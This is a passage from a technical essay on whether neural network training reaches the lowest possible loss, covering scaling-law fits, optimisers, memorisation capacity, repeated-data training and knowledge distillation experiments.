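| Coefficients | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
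|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Original, unrounded | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 2024 refit | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 2023 fit to C4 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Whichever coefficients we use, the smaller model's gap is about half of Chinchilla's or less. But its size term is about 0.17, so it is near the best a model of its size can do with this kind of training and still well above the irreducible loss. These figures only roughly indicate the real gap, because they are estimates for a 2022 training method applied to a newer model, and because loss per token depends on how a developer splits text into tokens.

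Heavy training is now normal for models with published weights. The figures for the last three models below come from *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70.6 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6.5 trillion | 200 |
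| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 |

Very small models can have much higher ratios. The developers of Qwen2.5 used 18 trillion tokens for the whole family, which comes to 36,000 per parameter for the half-billion-parameter version. The research group Epoch AI reported on its page *Open-weight models* in August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and many large models now use only some of theirs. DBRX, for example, has 132 billion parameters but only 36 billion active ones, and *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) lists 12 trillion training tokens for it. That is 91 tokens per parameter, or 333 per active parameter. The developers of many leading models, including GPT-4, have not published these figures.

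In the Chinchilla formula, the gap between a model's loss and its floor depends only on the number of training tokens, not on the ratio of tokens to parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore have the same gap of 0.03 as the 8-billion-parameter one. Small models get closer to their floors with a given amount of compute because they can train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula in which size and data interact, so the same amount of text brings a small model closer to its floor than a large one.

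### Whether small models reach their floor

The formula implies that training never quite closes the gap. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of the formula which suggests that training might nearly close it. The explanation uses a bowl like the one with two weights, but with infinitely many directions, from very steep to almost flat. Gradient descent reduces the loss along the steep directions first and takes longer along flatter ones. If the curvatures follow a power law, the remaining loss falls roughly as a power of the number of steps, as in the Chinchilla formula.

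A model of limited size has only some of these directions. Once training has run long enough to make progress along the flattest of them, no slower directions remain, so the gap shrinks exponentially. If real networks behaved like this, the formula would overstate the gap for small models after very long training.

Older experiments with very small models show little sign of this. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) reports that even models with 15 million parameters had not converged after 130 billion tokens, or about 8,700 tokens per parameter. Training four times as long lowered the validation loss by another 0.05. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a drop of about 0.07, which is reasonably close given the different data and models. According to the paper, talking about the converged performance of large models on text datasets of this size makes little sense.

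### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The runs used to fit the Chinchilla formula went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Applying the formula to 15 trillion tokens means extrapolating to 30 times the largest token count in those runs, and estimating the loss floor means extrapolating to infinite data. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the standard error of E alone at 0.03 nats, about as large as the whole gap their fit implies for the 8-billion-parameter model.

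The problem gets worse at larger scales. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the usual procedure to fit the formula to each of four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other coefficients that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest budget in the set. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

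Some of that spread arises because the usual fitting procedure often misses the best fit. But better fitting doesn't fully solve the problem. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit yet differed by a factor of 75.

The form of the equation is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the interaction between size and data from Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The resulting formula predicts losses better than Chinchilla's in most comparisons. On one collection of runs, it cut the error for models larger than those in the fit by about two thirds. But the error hardly changed for the most distant predictions, which matter most for estimating the loss floor.

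### The floor depends on the training recipe

Hoffmann and colleagues describe E + A/N^α as the loss of a perfectly trained model, but their fit extrapolates from one training recipe, which includes a dataset, a learning-rate schedule and an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). Another recipe might bring the same architecture to a lower loss, and distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, sometimes do beat ordinarily trained ones. If the extrapolation is right, the data term is therefore a minimum estimate of the gap to the architecture's lowest population loss, since no recipe can go below that loss.

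New optimisers give us one way to test how much the recipe matters. They are designed to speed up progress along flat directions, which was slow in the two-weight bowl. AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step separately, which doesn't help much when the steep and flat directions each involve many weights. SOAP estimates these directions within each layer and scales the steps along them. Muon makes each layer's step about equally large in all the directions it covers.

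SOAP and Muon usually beat AdamW given the same amount of data. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that both optimizers did so consistently for models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons. But Muon's steps took longer, so AdamW was ahead on language when the two were compared by running time.

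Estimates of how much computation Muon saves over AdamW vary. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computation as Muon to reach the same loss, and 2.01 times as much as a modified Muon. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one earlier study in which Muon needed 52% of AdamW's computation and another in which Muon's advantage shrank to a factor of about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

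It is much harder to tell whether a better optimiser lowers the floor or just approaches it faster. Volkova and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters using five optimisers and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each optimiser separately. E, the formula's estimate of the floor, was 2.11 for AdamW, 1.90 for Muon and 2.00 for SOAP. But E is supposed to be a property of the text, so it shouldn't depend on the optimiser. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) also fitted each optimiser separately and got the opposite order, with 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon.

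The floor for a particular size, E + A/N^α, is a fairer comparison. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, both pairs of fits put Muon's floor roughly 0.1 nats below AdamW's. If this were right, the AdamW floor would be well above the lowest loss the architecture can reach, and a compute-optimal model's gap to that loss would be more than twice the 0.08 nats in the Chinchilla example. This is weak evidence, however, because Volkova and colleagues found that removing a single run could change the fitted coefficients a lot while hardly changing the curve within the range of the data.

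They proposed a more stable formula in which all the optimisers share the same E, A, B, α and β, but each has its own multipliers for effective model size and effective data. Muon and SOAP behaved as if they had between 1.4 and 2.6 times as much data as AdamW. The size multiplier stayed between 0.95 and 1.02 for every optimiser, so the floor hardly changed. Doubling the effective data would cut Chinchilla's gap from 0.075 to 0.058 without changing its floor.

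This formula predicted the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller ones with less than half the error of the separate fits, but it fitted the existing runs less closely. I give more weight to the better predictions, so these optimisers probably mostly speed up training, though the runs don't rule out a lower loss floor.

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tried an optimiser that uses far more information about curvature. At each step, they approximated the loss with a quadratic based on the full Gauss–Newton matrix, then used a line search to choose how far to move towards the quadratic's minimum. With very large batches, a model with 150 million parameters reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while SOAP needed 292.

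The advantage disappeared at more ordinary batch sizes. When Abreu and colleagues fixed the training data at 3 billion tokens, their method and SOAP reached similar losses for batches of up to about 4 million tokens. Taking much better steps got little more out of the same text, which suggests that the amount of text was the main limit. This isn't a clean test of how low the architecture's loss could go, because they used Muon to find the minimum of each quadratic and expected ordinary small-batch Muon to limit how well their method could do.

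## Early stopping, repeated data and the minimum on a finite training set

The scaling laws describe loss on fresh text. How close a network gets to the lowest possible loss on its training examples depends largely on the amount of data per weight. Many image classifiers reach almost zero training loss. A language model trained on each passage only once cannot get close to zero, and developers who repeat their data usually stop while the training loss is still falling.

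### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with a random label for every training image. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can get them right only by memorising them. These are the accuracies without weight decay or other explicit measures against overfitting:

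| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Random labels took only a little longer to fit than true ones. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still got 95.2% of the random training labels right, without any tuning for that task.

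Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each. Their construction uses d weights to turn each example into a single number, then sorts the examples by that number. The network's n neurons have staggered thresholds, so that the first example activates only the first neuron, the second activates the first two, and so on. The first neuron's output weight is set to fit the first example, the second neuron's to correct the remaining error on the second example, and so on up to the last. For the 50,000 cropped images of CIFAR-10, this takes about 102,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has. The proof shows only that such weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary training found weights that fit the labels.

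An old explanation for why networks do well on new data was that they can represent only fairly simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label result rules this out, because the same networks that fit random labels also do well on new data when trained on real labels.

The claim that training finds a global minimum is based on results like these. In *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 to near-zero loss and found that the weights moved closer to their final values with every epoch. They then proved convergence to a global minimum, but the proof assumes that some finite weights achieve zero loss and that the steps keep pointing towards such weights. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, so the first assumption is at best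 approximately true for these networks, and it is not even approximately true for a model that cannot fit its data.

### A network that could fit its data but doesn't

Training may not fit the data exactly even when a network has enough weights to do so. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, trained networks with 10,000 neurons to predict a number from five inputs. The true relationship was linear, with random noise added to the answers. With small training sets, the networks fitted every example exactly, including the noise, and predicted new examples poorly. With more than about 3,000 examples, they no longer fitted every example exactly and instead converged to something close to the best linear fit. Their test loss was then close to the variance of the noise, which no predictor can beat.

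These networks had far more weights than examples, so an exact fit was still possible. Boursier and Flammarion trace the failure to find it to the start of training. When the initial weights are very small, neurons change direction much faster than they grow. With little data, they can settle into many different directions. With plenty of data from a linear source, there are essentially two, so thousands of neurons act like two. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons lined up closely with the straight-line solution, compared with 31% for 500 examples. A network of two effective neurons cannot fit the noise in each example, and more training does not help because the network has converged to a local minimum.

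For such a network, the answer is no to the third question, whether the training loss is about as low as the architecture allows, and yes or nearly yes to the other four. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, linear data and small initial weights, and it requires very many examples per input dimension. In experiments, Boursier and Flammarion saw similar behaviour with a more complicated source, a smoother type of neuron and the Adam optimiser. They note that exact fits are common in classification and much rarer when the network predicts a number.

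### Stopping before the training loss bottoms out

If a network can fit noise, the lowest training loss may not give the best predictions. Early stopping deals with this in a few steps:

1. Set aside some examples as validation data and do not train on them.
2. Measure the validation loss at regular intervals during training and save the weights each time.
3. Stop when the validation loss has risen for a while, and keep the saved weights with the lowest value.

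Since this procedure picks the weights that do best on the validation data, estimating their performance without bias requires a third set of examples. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own figures. Without other measures against overfitting, their ImageNet network reached a test accuracy of 63.2% partway through training and finished at 59.8%. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.6% and finished at 67.2%. On CIFAR-10, they saw no benefit from stopping early.

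When to stop training also depends on what developers measure. In the long CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, validation loss rose while validation error fell, so stopping when validation loss began to rise would have kept a network that misclassified more images than the one trained longer.

Developers who stop training early deliberately leave the training loss higher than they could get it. They do this to improve predictions, and whether it would also guard against dangerous behaviour is a separate question.

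### Changes after the training loss has settled

Different networks can have the same training loss, even when that loss is zero. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly. Every step of gradient descent moves the weights by a multiple of (1, 2), so training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), and training that starts from (5, −5) ends at (7, −1). For a new input of (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 7.

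Double descent is one result of this freedom. Statisticians traditionally expected test error to fall as models grow, because larger models capture more of the real pattern, and then to rise as they begin to fit noise. In double descent, it then falls again. Test error peaks where models are only just able to fit the training set, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains. A model of that size has few ways to fit the data and may have to distort its predictions elsewhere to match every noisy example. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training can end up at one that predicts better between them. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), larger models in the second descent have similar training losses but can be more compressible. The effect also appears in linear models, and researchers described it about three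 decades ago.

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during one long training run. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates double descent with image networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. Someone who stopped such a run at the first rise would miss the second fall. However, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is not expected under ordinary practices such as early stopping and generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models.

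Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a more dramatic case when they trained networks on small datasets generated by simple mathematical rules. In some runs, a network fitted its training examples while its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance, then rose to perfect long afterwards. The training loss was near its floor for most of the time in between.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain this with the overall size of the weights. The training loss is high for very small weights, then drops and stays flat as the weights get larger. The test loss is lowest at a moderate weight size and rises on either side. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still have a high test loss. If weight decay slowly shrinks the weights, the training loss stays low while the test loss falls to its minimum. Liu and colleagues used this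 explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from the mathematical tasks.

A general method can start forming long before test accuracy suddenly jumps. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* discusses work in which Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned modular addition (addition on a clock face). The parts that eventually did the general calculation had started forming almost at the beginning of training, while memorised answers still determined nearly all of the output. The post speculates that a misaligned algorithm could build up unnoticed in the same way. This goes far beyond the evidence, since the network was tiny and had far more weights than it needed, and the post expresses uncertainty about whether the finding carries over to large language models. One commenter argued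 that each new piece of machinery makes a different algorithm, with its own region of the loss surface, but this is mostly a dispute about what counts as one algorithm. On either view, the training loss did not show which method the network would end up using.

The training objective still guided changes to these networks after the fit was nearly perfect, because a cross-entropy loss close to zero still has a small gradient and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. So a small remaining difference in the objective can accompany a very large difference in behaviour on new inputs.

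### Why a language model cannot memorise its training text

A typical language model is trained on many more tokens than it has weights, so it cannot memorise its whole training set as the image classifiers did. How much it could memorise depends on how much information each weight can hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information and earlier tokens didn't help predict it. Any loss below 11 bits per token on the training sequences therefore had to come from memorisation. They trained small GPT-style models on more and more sequences until the total number of memorised bits levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or one token for every three parameters. Storing the weights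 at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

A compute-optimal model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. If it used all its capacity for rote storage, it could save

3.6 ÷ 20 = 0.18 bits per token,

or about 0.12 nats. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.97 nats for Chinchilla, so this would be a reduction of about 6%, and it would leave no capacity for grammar, facts or anything else that helps with new text. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the saving would be only 0.002 bits per token.

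Morris and colleagues call their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter a lower bound on capacity, because they measured it on trained models and gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with another family of small transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the number depends on the setup.

The storage capacity of the weights also limits how low training loss can go. A weight stored in 32 bits cannot hold more than 32 bits of information. If the irreducible loss of text is about 2.6 bits per token, as the refitted Chinchilla formula suggests, then 20 tokens contain about 52 bits that no general knowledge can predict. For a model trained on 20 tokens per weight, even a perfect optimiser could therefore not get the average training loss below about 1 bit per token.

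In practice, one pass through the training data falls far short of filling a model's storage capacity with memorised text. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a model trained on 8 million random sequences had filled only about half of its measured capacity when training ended after roughly 250 passes.

We can check how much a model has memorised by trying to tell from its loss whether a passage was in its training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a small text dataset, this test scored 96%, while guessing would score 50%. With nine times as much data, the score fell to 55%. Morris and colleagues' formula predicts that the test is useless on an average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. For such a model, training loss and population loss are almost the same.

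### Training on the same text more than once

This changes when developers train a model on the same text many times. They have a growing reason to do so, because pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* was an early large study of the question, with more than 400 models. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with only 0.5% higher validation loss than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe how the value of repetition fades, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula

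D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15)),

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have done as much good. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. But the real runs sometimes got worse, and the loss of models trained for 44 epochs began to rise partway through. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare ended with higher loss than a single pass over the same text. They measured the value of repetition by comparing each run with models trained for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of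 a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. With a fixed body of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if developers had only 200 million tokens but unlimited computation. With the usual settings, more epochs kept lowering the training loss, but the validation loss eventually started rising. Making the model larger eventually hurt too. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, and 8 epochs. The smallest, with 150 million, did best with 0.8 and 16 epochs.

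They got a further improvement from ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their outputs.

| Recipe, all with 200 million tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
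| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Only the first loss was measured directly. The others come from extending fitted curves to infinity, and the last comes from a curve fitted to points that were themselves extrapolated. That last estimate implies that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, with five 1.4-billion-parameter models, was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

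The models in the best ensembles trained for about twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay. Each member overfitted more, but averaging more than made up for it. So how far developers should lower the training loss depends on whether they plan to use the model alone or in an ensemble.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that the best stopping point also depends heavily on batch size. With one billion unique tokens, tuning the batch size moved the best stopping point from 8 epochs to 20 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 40 to 112 for a 153-million-parameter model. Further changes, including cutting the text into new sequences every epoch and applying weight decay to the token embeddings, raised it to 32 epochs for the larger model and 240 for the smaller one. These numbers are much higher than Chai and Xiong's, partly because Min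 was looking for the lowest loss a model of fixed size could reach, regardless of how much compute that took, and retuned the training for repeated text.

Min chose the final weights by validation loss, and the best batch size for the larger model was 64 sequences. Late in training, batches of 16 and 512 both gave a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than batches of 64.

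## What knowledge distillation shows about unreached minima

Scaling laws extrapolate a curve to estimate how low a network's loss could go. Knowledge distillation can sometimes prove that a lower loss is possible, by producing a network that has it. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another, already trained network (the teacher) on a set of inputs. Students are often smaller than their teachers, and they often do better than identical networks trained on the data alone.

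A student's weights are one of the settings that its architecture allows. If they have a lower loss than the weights ordinary training found for that architecture, then ordinary training did not find the lowest loss, however the better weights were found. Which question this answers depends on which loss is lower. If the student has a lower population loss, ordinary training fell short of the lowest population loss the architecture allows, so the answer to the fourth question is no. The third question is about the training loss, and answering it requires the student's loss on the original training labels, which few experiments report. Neither comparison shows how far the student itself is from the irreducible loss.

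### The distillation loss

A classifier first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. It then turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax formula,

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ),

where τ is the temperature, normally 1. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at a temperature of 1, and 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23 at a temperature of 4. Raising the temperature therefore increases the influence of the less likely answers on the student's training.

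For each input, the distillation loss is

−τ² Σ_i p_i log q_i,

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature τ. The factor τ² keeps the gradient from shrinking as the temperature rises. The loss is lowest when q equals p. At a temperature of 1, the excess over this lowest value is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Ordinary cross-entropy is the same formula with τ = 1 and with p equal to 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for every other answer. Developers can also minimise a weighted sum of the two losses.

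### Students that do better on new data

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained shallow networks, with one hidden layer, to recognise speech sounds in the TIMIT recordings. They then trained shallow students on the same 1.1 million examples, replacing the labels with the average logits of nine deeper teacher networks. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with 16 teachers. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, gave each student the same architecture as its single teacher, so the teacher's error shows how well ordinary training does with that architecture.

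| Task | Network | Test error, trained on labels | Test error, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 8,000 hidden neurons | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| TIMIT | 400,000 hidden neurons | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | One convolutional layer | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four convolutional layers | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smallest DenseNet | 18.3% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest DenseNet | 16.9% | 16.0% |

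(A convolutional layer applies the same small filters all over an image. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and DenseNet is a type of image classifier.)

The smaller TIMIT student slightly outperformed a network of about the same size with three hidden layers, which had an error of 21.9%. Ba and Caruana concluded that shallow networks are limited mainly by how researchers train them, not by what they can represent. Their students had an extra linear layer to speed up training, but merging it into the next layer leaves the outputs unchanged, so the better weights were already available to the shallow network.

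They also reported a much larger improvement on CIFAR-10, where error fell from 21.8% to 14.2%. But those students trained on a million extra images that the teachers had labelled, so the comparison mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of more data.

Urban and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each kind of network, so a badly chosen learning rate is less likely to explain why the ordinary networks did worse. Distillation helped the weakest architecture most. Students with no convolutional layers never got above about 74% accuracy, while the 16 teachers together reached 93.8%. This suggests that such networks cannot represent what the teachers learned, but training may have missed good weights for the students too.

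Furlanello and colleagues' results were less consistent than they look in the table. All four of their DenseNets improved on CIFAR-100, by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 three of eight students did worse than their teachers. They also tested two language models on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, and after distillation the test loss was 0.047 nats lower for the larger model and 0.039 nats lower for the smaller one.

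The results for those two language models answer the fourth question most directly, because the other experiments measured error rates, and a model can have a lower error rate but a higher loss. For both models, there were weights with a lower loss on new text that the first round of training had not found. The experiments don't show whether the first round had also failed to minimise the training loss.

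### Lower loss on new data with higher training loss

A student can have a lower population loss and a higher training loss than an ordinary network. Suppose that "yes" follows a certain context 90% of the time, but by chance follows it 93 of the 100 times the context appears in the training text. An ordinary network at the exact training minimum gives "yes" a probability of 0.93. A teacher trained on other text might give it 0.88, and a student that matches the teacher will too, which is closer to the true frequency but further from the frequency in the training text.

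| | Probability of "yes" | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.93 | 0.254 | 0.331 |
| Distilled student | 0.88 | 0.267 | 0.327 |

The student does better on new text even though ordinary training had left no training loss to remove. It improves because the teacher's probabilities contain less noise than the labels.

Something like this probably explains the gains on CIFAR-100. Furlanello and colleagues mention that teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images. Such a network has little training loss left to remove, so its student cannot be doing better because of a large reduction in training loss. They contrast this with Penn Treebank, where the training loss was far from its minimum. The Penn Treebank students might also have reached a lower training loss, but the published figures cover only validation and test data.

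Softer targets can help a student network even when they come from a less accurate teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation in Generations* (2018), an ordinary ResNet-18 had an error of 30.50% on ImageNet. A teacher trained to spread its probability over several classes had a higher error, 32.52%, but its student's error was 30.28%. After four more generations, each taught by the one before, the error was 29.60%.

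The extra information in soft targets is not the whole explanation either. Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all the classes except its top choice, removing the information about which wrong answers were plausible. The four DenseNet students still beat their teachers on CIFAR-100, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

### Distillation as regularisation

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting quirks of its training set. Examples include weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Ba and Caruana suggested that distillation also regularises the student. Their shallow networks trained on the labels began to overfit before they became as accurate as the deep networks, while the students trained on a teacher's outputs did not. Urban and colleagues found that adding weight decay or dropout reduced their students' accuracy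 by several percentage points, which makes sense if the teacher's outputs were already regularising them.

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) analyzed a linear model, where the mechanism is easy to see. If the model is trained from zero with very small steps, then by time t it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to the best fit along a direction with eigenvalue λ. A student trained on this model's outputs covers another such fraction of the distance to the model's own incomplete fit, so the student's total progress toward the best fit is the product of the two fractions.

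For example, suppose the teacher and the student both train for a time of 10, on data with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1. Both cover more than 99.9% of the distance along the first direction. Along the second, the teacher covers 63% and the student only 40%. If the second direction contains mostly noise, the student will predict better than the teacher even though it fits the original labels less closely. Stopping a single training run early has a similar effect. If both models train to convergence, the difference disappears.

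In experiments with real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues found that students systematically exaggerated their teachers' confidence. Students were typically even less confident than the teacher where it was unsure on image tasks, and even more confident where it was already confident on most language tasks. These differences usually appeared on the training data too, including when student and teacher had the same architecture. So the students were not at the minimum of the distillation loss, which may partly explain why they did well.

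A much larger set of experiments tested whether the teacher's knowledge is needed at all. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text. They compared distilled students with two kinds of control:

- Some networks started from the same weights as the teacher and trained on the labels, with the data in a different order.
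- Others trained on a mixture of the labels and a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability.

The fake teacher often produced the largest improvements in accuracy and loss. It contains no knowledge, but it penalises overconfidence. With ten classes and a weight of 0.1 on the fake teacher, the target probability for the labelled answer is 0.91 instead of 1. A network that fits this target exactly has a training loss of 0.094 on the original labels, while an ordinary network's loss on a separable task can approach zero. The better performance on new data therefore clearly does not indicate a lower training loss here.

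Regularisation cannot fully explain the results of experiments that train the student without labels, because a student trained only on equal probabilities would learn to guess. The TIMIT students and most of the CIFAR-100 students had no labels, so everything they learned about the task came through the teacher. Still, the controls show that we cannot treat every gain from distillation as knowledge that ordinary training failed to extract. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that students that clearly became more like their teachers tended to copy wrong predictions more than correct ones.

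None of this weakens the conclusion about population loss. If a regularised student has a lower population loss, the architecture allows that loss, however the student reached it. Regularisation matters for the third question because it explains how a student can improve without reducing the training loss.

### Experiments that measured the training loss

In *DOT*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues compared image networks trained with and without a teacher. Adding an ordinary distillation loss raised the networks' loss on the training labels but improved their accuracy on new images, from 72.5% to 73.3% for a small ResNet on CIFAR-100.

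The researchers suspected that the distillation loss was still too high, and that it and the label loss were pulling the weights in different directions. They therefore gave the distillation gradient more momentum than the label gradient. Momentum is an optimiser setting that carries part of the previous steps into the next one. Test accuracy rose to 75.1%, and the training loss on the labels fell below that of both ordinary distillation and training without a teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the same change raised one student's test accuracy from 58.4% to 64.0%, above its teacher's 63.0%.

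This is direct evidence on the third question. The student's final weights had a lower training loss than ordinary training found for the same architecture, so ordinary training had not reached the minimum. The size of the difference should be read cautiously, because the higher momentum also changes the effective step size, and better settings might have lowered the ordinary network's loss too. All the networks also used weight decay, so none was minimising the training loss alone. Under both explanations, an ordinary, reasonably tuned run still ends above the lowest training loss.

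### When the teacher's weights are a perfect solution

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and then trained a second ResNet-20 to copy its outputs. Because the architectures are identical, the student would match the teacher's outputs exactly if it had the same weights. We therefore know the lowest possible distillation loss without extrapolating a loss curve or guessing what the architecture can represent.

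The student did not reach it. After 300 epochs, its top choice agreed with the teacher's on 78.95% of the training images. Stanton and colleagues tried several ways to rule out simple explanations:

- They trained for longer. Agreement rose to 83.3% after 5,000 epochs, but only about two points of that came after epoch 1,000.
- They replaced stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, and agreement got worse.
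- They removed the usual normalisation layers, which store statistics during training and can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. The replacement layers have no such problem.
- They removed weight decay from the long runs, so that it could not favour a different solution.

They then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. If θ_r is a random starting point and θ_t is the teacher, the student started at

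λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_r.

With λ at 0.25 or below, training still ended at a distillation loss well above the minimum. At 0.375, the loss suddenly dropped to its lowest value and agreement rose to nearly 100%. The optimiser could reach the solution when it started close enough to it. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not help, as agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a new random start.

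This experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the others. The reference loss is known exactly, the student is judged on the same loss it was trained to minimise, and the argument doesn't rely on better performance on new data. For this network and this loss, the answer to the third question is no.

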